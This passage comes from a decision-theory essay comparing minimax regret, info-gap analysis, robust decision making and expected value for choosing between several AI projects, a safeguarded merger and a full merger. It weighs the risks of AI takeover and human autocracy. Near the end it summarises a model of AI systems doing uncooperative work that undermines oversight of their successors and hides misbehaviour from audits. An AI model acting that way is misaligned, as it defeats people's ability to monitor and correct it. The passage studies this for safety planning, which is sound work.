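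Savage meant his rule for people who are vague about probabilities and can find an option whose largest regret seems acceptably small. According to Lempert and colleagues, he acknowledged that the rule can be too sensitive to unlikely disasters. He also acknowledged that it can be undemocratic in a group, because a view counts equally whether one person holds it or a thousand do. For example, one delegate who insisted that World B was possible could block a merger that everyone else wanted.

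Adding an option that minimax regret rejects can also change which option it picks. Suppose someone adds an unchecked monopoly, with twice the merger's effect on both risks, to the original two options. The monopoly's loss is 0.34 in both worlds. Because it is the best option in World A, the largest regret for several projects rises from 0.055 to 0.110. The merger's largest regret stays at 0.070, and the monopoly's is 0.140. Minimax regret therefore picks the merger instead of several projects.

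A defender of the rule can answer that regret should depend on what was achievable. If the monopoly was a real option, keeping several projects in World A wasted a larger opportunity. It is then important to list only feasible options, and the parties may disagree about which ones are feasible. A delegate who wanted a merger would have reason to exaggerate how feasible the monopoly was.

### Adding a safeguarded project

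A merged project with strict safeguards might offer a compromise. Suppose it achieves 70% of the full merger's reduction in AI takeover risk but adds only 30% as much autocracy risk. The cut a is then 0.14 in both worlds, while b is 0.15 in World A and 0.6 in World B.

| | Loss in World A | Loss in World B | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several projects | 0.4500 | 0.200 | 0.055 |
| Safeguarded project | 0.4015 | 0.209 | 0.009 |
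| Full merger | 0.3950 | 0.270 | 0.070 |

The safeguarded project is now the best choice under minimax regret by a wide margin, but the full merger is still the best choice under maxmin because it is slightly better in World A.

The next table varies the 70/30 assumption.

| Benefit kept | Share of added autocracy risk | Safeguarded project's largest regret | Maxmin picks | Minimax regret picks |
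|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | 0.006 | safeguarded project | safeguarded project |
| 70% | 30% | 0.009 | full merger | safeguarded project |
| 50% | 50% | 0.035 | full merger | safeguarded project |
| 70% | 80% | 0.059 | full merger | several projects |
| 70% | 100% | 0.079 | full merger | several projects |

If the project keeps 70% of the benefit, it wins under minimax regret as long as it adds less than 76% of the full merger's autocracy risk. If it adds 30% of that risk, it needs to keep only about a tenth of the benefit. But a project that keeps half the benefit and adds half the risk also wins, even though its ratio of benefit to risk is no better than a full merger's. It wins because it lies between the extremes, which limits its largest possible regret, so a win under this rule is weak evidence that the safeguards are good.

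The last row is the most worrying, because the safeguards fail completely and the project is worse than an ordinary merger. Forethought's doubts about safeguards make this possibility hard to rule out. If we add a third world that is like World B except that the safeguards fail, the safeguarded project's loss there is 0.279, and its largest regret across the three worlds is 0.079. Minimax regret then favours several projects again. The case for the compromise therefore depends less on the exact percentages than on whether the parties take total failure of the safeguards seriously.

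### How wrong the estimates can be

Info-gap analysis starts from a best estimate and asks how wrong it could be before the result became unacceptable. Ben-Haim (2001), in *Decision trade-offs under severe info-gap uncertainty*, represents the possible errors as nested sets around the estimate. A number α measures how large the errors can be, so each increase in α admits every earlier possibility and some new ones. The analyst does not say how likely any of them is. The robustness of an option is

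the largest α for which the worst result within that set still meets a chosen requirement.

In the base case, the worst combination of errors makes a and m smaller and r, b and c larger. If all five inputs are off by the same proportion α, the merger's benefit falls to 0.030·(1 − α)² and its cost rises to 0.025·(1 + α)³. The two are equal when α is about 0.037, so an adverse error of about 4% in every input makes the merger's cost exceed its benefit.

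Even a large margin gives less protection than it seems to. If the benefit were ten times the loss, an error of about 45% would still reverse the conclusion, and many disagreements about these inputs are larger than that.

Using the same percentage for every input treats them as equally uncertain. Ben-Haim's example of an investment portfolio allows larger errors for assets whose values tend to vary more. Here, that would mean moving each input by the same fraction of the distance from its base-case value to the adverse end of its range. Moving the inputs just 2% of that distance reverses the result of the comparison, because the ranges for b and r extend so far upward.

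Robustness also falls as the requirement becomes stricter. A merger in the base case has a net benefit of 0.005, so anyone who insists on at least that much can tolerate no adverse error. Someone willing to accept a net loss of up to 0.01 can tolerate errors of about 11%, rising to about 17% for a loss of up to 0.02. Ben-Haim compares choosing a requirement to gambling, because the decision-maker has to decide how much security to trade for reward.

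Errors can also be favourable. Ben-Haim's "opportunity function" gives the smallest error that would make a windfall possible. For a merger to have a net benefit of 0.03, six times the base-case figure, all five inputs would have to be about 20% better than estimated.

The safeguarded project remains the better choice under larger errors. If the 70/30 assumption is treated as certain, adverse errors of about 21% in the five inputs would make it worse than several projects. If the 70% and the 30% can also be wrong by the same proportion, errors of about 15% would be enough.

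The main objection to info-gap analysis is that it needs a good estimate to start from. A critic's guide, *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory*, argues that its test of robustness is local and that it is really a maximin model (another name for maxmin). Both criticisms have force here. Starting from World A, a full merger tolerates errors of up to about 23%, but starting from World B, it is already the worse option, so it tolerates none. At any given α, the test considers only the worst case.

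Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision* describes the purpose of info-gap analysis as finding how far data and models can be wrong while the result remains adequate. This analysis is useful when people already rely on an estimate, because low robustness shows them that they shouldn't. High robustness is less informative, because the truth may be much further from the estimate than they think.

### Robust decision making step by step

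In robust decision making, Lempert and colleagues want analysts to look for options that perform reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across many plausible futures and under different people's values, rather than for the best option under one forecast. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, says that the computation is meant to improve decisions rather than predictions.

The analysis begins by listing the available actions, the uncertainties outside the decision-maker's control, the measures of success, and the relationships that connect them. For centralization, the actions are to keep several projects, create a safeguarded project, or merge fully. The uncertainties are the five inputs, although r also reflects people's values. The measure of success is regret, and the relationships are those in the formula for net benefit.

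Next, the analyst generates a large and varied set of futures. Lempert and colleagues would rather include a few impossible futures than omit one that matters, because the analyst can examine and remove implausible ones later. Each of the five inputs can take the bottom of its range, its base-case value or the top, which gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations. Removing the six in which the chances of AI takeover and human autocracy under a full merger would add up to more than 100% leaves 237. Here, the safeguarded project has 70% of the merger's effect on AI takeover, whether that effect is good or bad, and adds 30% as much autocracy risk as the merger.

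The analyst then decides what counts as failure. If failure means regret above 0.03, equivalent to a 3-percentage-point increase in the chance of AI takeover, a full merger fails in 87 futures, several projects in 64 and the safeguarded project in 59, so none of the options is robust across the whole set.

The next step is "scenario discovery", which looks for the conditions under which an option fails. It defines a scenario as a set of futures in which a proposed policy misses its goals (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015, *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*). Traditional planners write a few scenarios in advance, and critics often see the choice of scenarios as arbitrary. In scenario discovery, the policy's failures determine the scenarios.

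*Scenario discovery* (2025), a university lecture that draws on work by Bryant and Lempert, lists three qualities of a good scenario. It has high coverage, meaning its conditions capture most of the option's failures. It has high density, meaning the option fails in most futures that meet those conditions. Its conditions are also easy to understand. These aims often conflict, since simple conditions can miss some failures or include many successes. Algorithms usually search for the conditions, but 237 futures are few enough to sort with the formula.

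| Option | It mostly fails when | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several projects | m is 0.40 and a is at least 0.2 | 90% | 72% |
| Safeguarded project | b is 2, c is at least 0.10 and r is at least 0.5 | 75% | 41% |
| Full merger | b is at least 0.5, c is at least 0.10 and r is at least 0.5 | 81% | 63% |

Keeping several projects mostly fails when AI takeover is likely and a merger would substantially reduce the risk. A full merger fails under much less extreme conditions than the safeguarded project, because b needs to be only 0.5 rather than 2. The full merger also fails in all 24 futures in which m is 0.40 and a is negative, because it then makes an already likely AI takeover more likely.

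The safeguarded project has low coverage because it can fail in opposite ways. In 17 of its 59 failures, the autocracy risk is small and a full merger would greatly reduce a large risk of AI takeover, so the safeguards give up too much safety. In most of the others, even 30% of the added autocracy risk is too much, or the merger raises the risk of AI takeover.

These counts are not probabilities, because nothing implies that the 237 futures are equally likely. They also depend on the definition of failure. The safeguarded project is a compromise that often has a small regret, but if failure means regret above 0.05, it fails in only 25 futures, compared with 51 for several projects and 65 for a full merger.

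With the larger set of futures, having several projects also becomes the best option under both worst-case rules, maxmin and minimax regret. It was best under neither in the table with two worlds and three options. The largest loss is now 0.775 with several projects, 0.888 with the safeguarded project and 1.365 with a full merger. (A loss can exceed 1 because r can be 1.5.) The largest regrets, in the same order, are 0.160, 0.236 and 0.765.

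A fair objection to worst-case rules is that whoever chooses which futures to include largely decides the outcome. Removing the 21 futures in which a merger raises the chance of autocracy from 25% to 75% makes minimax regret pick the safeguarded project again, with a largest regret of 0.118. Expected value has a similar problem, since someone has to choose the probabilities. The problem is worse for worst-case rules because a very unlikely future can completely determine a worst case but has little effect on an average. Robust decision making reduces the problem by showing the conditions under which each option fails, instead of only the single worst future, so the parties can argue about whether those conditions are plausible.

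The last step is to improve the options and repeat the analysis. Lempert and colleagues demonstrated the method on global sustainable development, with RAND experts standing in for people with different views. They found that no fixed strategy was robust and turned to strategies that set milestones and respond to what happens later.

### Signs that would trigger a change of course

An adaptive plan needs signposts, which Lempert and colleagues define as observations that warn of a need to change the mix of actions. The formula can show how large a change should trigger a switch. Under the 70/30 assumption, several projects are best when a·m/(r·b·c) is below 0.43, and a full merger is best when it is above 2.33. The safeguarded project is best between those limits, which include the base-case value of 1.2. The table gives the corresponding limits for each input, or pair of inputs, with the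 others at their base-case values.

| Quantity | Several projects best | Full merger best | What to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of AI takeover, m | below 0.05 | above 0.29 | what safety audits find in new and old AI systems |
| Cut in that chance, a | below 0.07 | above 0.39 | whether China merges its projects, and whether regulation slows Western companies |
| Added chance of autocracy, b·c | above 0.14 | below 0.026 | whether a merged project admits inspectors and shares its models, and how far the leading company is ahead of its rivals |
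| Badness ratio, r | above 1.4 | below 0.26 | who would control the project |

The limits allow the estimates to change far more before the verdict reverses than in the choice between a full merger and several projects, where lowering m from 0.15 to 0.125 reversed it. The table combines b and c because one company's growing lead would raise c but lower b.

None of these signs measures an input directly. The research group EleutherAI has built a model of whether people can keep control of AI systems that help build their successors. The model divides the AI systems' work into cooperative work, which helps people oversee future systems, and uncooperative work, which makes future systems harder to oversee. Under its central assumptions, the uncooperative share settles at about 25%, above the 10% that EleutherAI treats as high risk.

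In the model, observed misbehaviour usually rises with actual misbehaviour, even though uncooperative systems undermine supervision. But every safe path looks almost the same as some dangerous path, while many dangerous paths have no safe lookalike. Alarming readings are therefore more informative than reassuring ones, so a plan should require stronger evidence to relax precautions than to tighten them.

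Better audits can also make AI systems seem to be getting worse when only the measurements have improved. EleutherAI recommends keeping old audit methods to use on new systems, and testing old systems with new methods to see how much misbehaviour the earlier audits missed. EleutherAI found some support in Anthropic's published model cards for its prediction that newer audits reveal more misbehaviour in the same system.

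Some people may have an interest in ignoring the signs. Lempert and colleagues warn that decision-makers can pretend to be adaptive to postpone hard choices. Agreeing on the response before anyone knows the evidence is a partial remedy. In their example, an environmental assessment before a construction project may win the most support if everyone believes that its findings will decide whether building goes ahead. A charter for a merged project could similarly require members to break up the project if it refused an inspection.

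### Undoing a merger and waiting to merge

An adaptive plan works only if its later steps are still possible. Separate projects can usually merge later. Breaking up a merged project would be technically simple, since several companies could each receive a copy of its model weights, but it would be politically difficult. The people who would have to order the break-up might benefit from the project or depend on its AI systems, and they would most need to act when the project was most powerful.

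A charter could make break-up the default, for example by expiring after two years unless every founding government voted to renew it. Project leaders who wanted to continue without that vote would at least have to defy a clear rule. Dividing the weights and the data centres among countries would make defiance harder. But a government that doubts these measures would work should treat the merger as permanent when deciding whether to join.

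Waiting has its own irreversible effects. A company might gain a lead that others can't close, a foreign state might steal model weights, or an AI takeover might happen before the merger. Even if none of these happens, a late merger leaves less time to improve safety.

A simple example compares the two risks. Suppose Worlds A and B are equally likely, and the parties will soon learn which one they are in. They could wait and merge only in World A, losing a share L of the reduction in AI takeover risk because of the delay. Or they could merge fully now and try to undo the merger if they turn out to be in World B, with a probability x of succeeding before it does any harm. Merging first is better if

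x > 1 − 1.14·L.

If waiting loses none of the reduction, merging first is never better. If waiting loses a quarter of it, merging first is better only if the chance of undoing a mistaken merger is above 71%. If waiting loses half, that chance must be above 43%. If waiting loses more than about 69%, a late merger is no longer worthwhile even in World A.

The amount of time the signs would give is very uncertain. In EleutherAI's model, the median failing path reaches a 20% uncooperative share about 1.4 years after AI systems contribute as much to AI development as people do, and the fastest paths reach it in about five months. These times assume simple exponential growth. Governments that waited for the warning before negotiating a joint project would probably be too late on the fastest paths.

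They could shorten the delay by drafting a charter, agreeing on voting rules and testing how to divide the weights in advance. Meanwhile, they could fund the measures that Forethought considers useful whether there is one project or several. Preparation might also make a bad merger easier, if officials later used the legal powers and left out the safeguards. Laws that brought the powers and safeguards into force together would reduce this danger.

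EleutherAI points out that being able to halt AI development entirely would require giving a regulator enormous power. Information about the risks is easier to share than control over AI, so many companies and governments could act on a reliable warning without a central authority. A system that provided such warnings would partly substitute for centralization and lower *a*, though EleutherAI does not claim to have built one.

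### The case for averaging anyway

People who favour expected value can argue that the other rules still rely on probabilities without stating them. Anyone who prefers a full merger to several projects in the two-world table is acting as if World A had more than a 56% chance, and anyone who uses maxmin is acting as if World A were certain. Someone with no idea which world is real could assign each 50%, which gives expected losses of 0.325 for several projects, 0.333 for a full merger and 0.305 for the safeguarded project.

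The objection to an even split is that it is no easier to defend than any other split and depends on how someone divides the possibilities. Splitting World B into two versions and giving all three worlds an equal chance would lower the probability of World A from a half to a third. The means in the Monte Carlo calculation were no more robust, since changing the unit of loss reversed the verdict. A group also has no single set of beliefs to average over, and its members may refuse to accept a compromise figure.

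Lempert and colleagues accept the use of probabilities but think they can be more useful late in an analysis, when only a few important uncertainties remain. They recommend asking how different the probabilities would have to be to change the conclusion. They also acknowledge that choosing a robust option means treating some futures as unimportant. This is close to giving those futures a low probability, but the parties can see which futures they are setting aside.

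With the 70/30 assumption, the safeguarded project has the lowest expected loss if the probability of World A is between about 16% and 90%. People who disagree widely about that probability can therefore make the same choice, even if each of them maximizes expected value. They still have to agree that the safeguards are likely enough to hold. If the two worlds are equally likely, the safeguarded project is the best option as long as its safeguards have less than about a 45% chance of failing completely.
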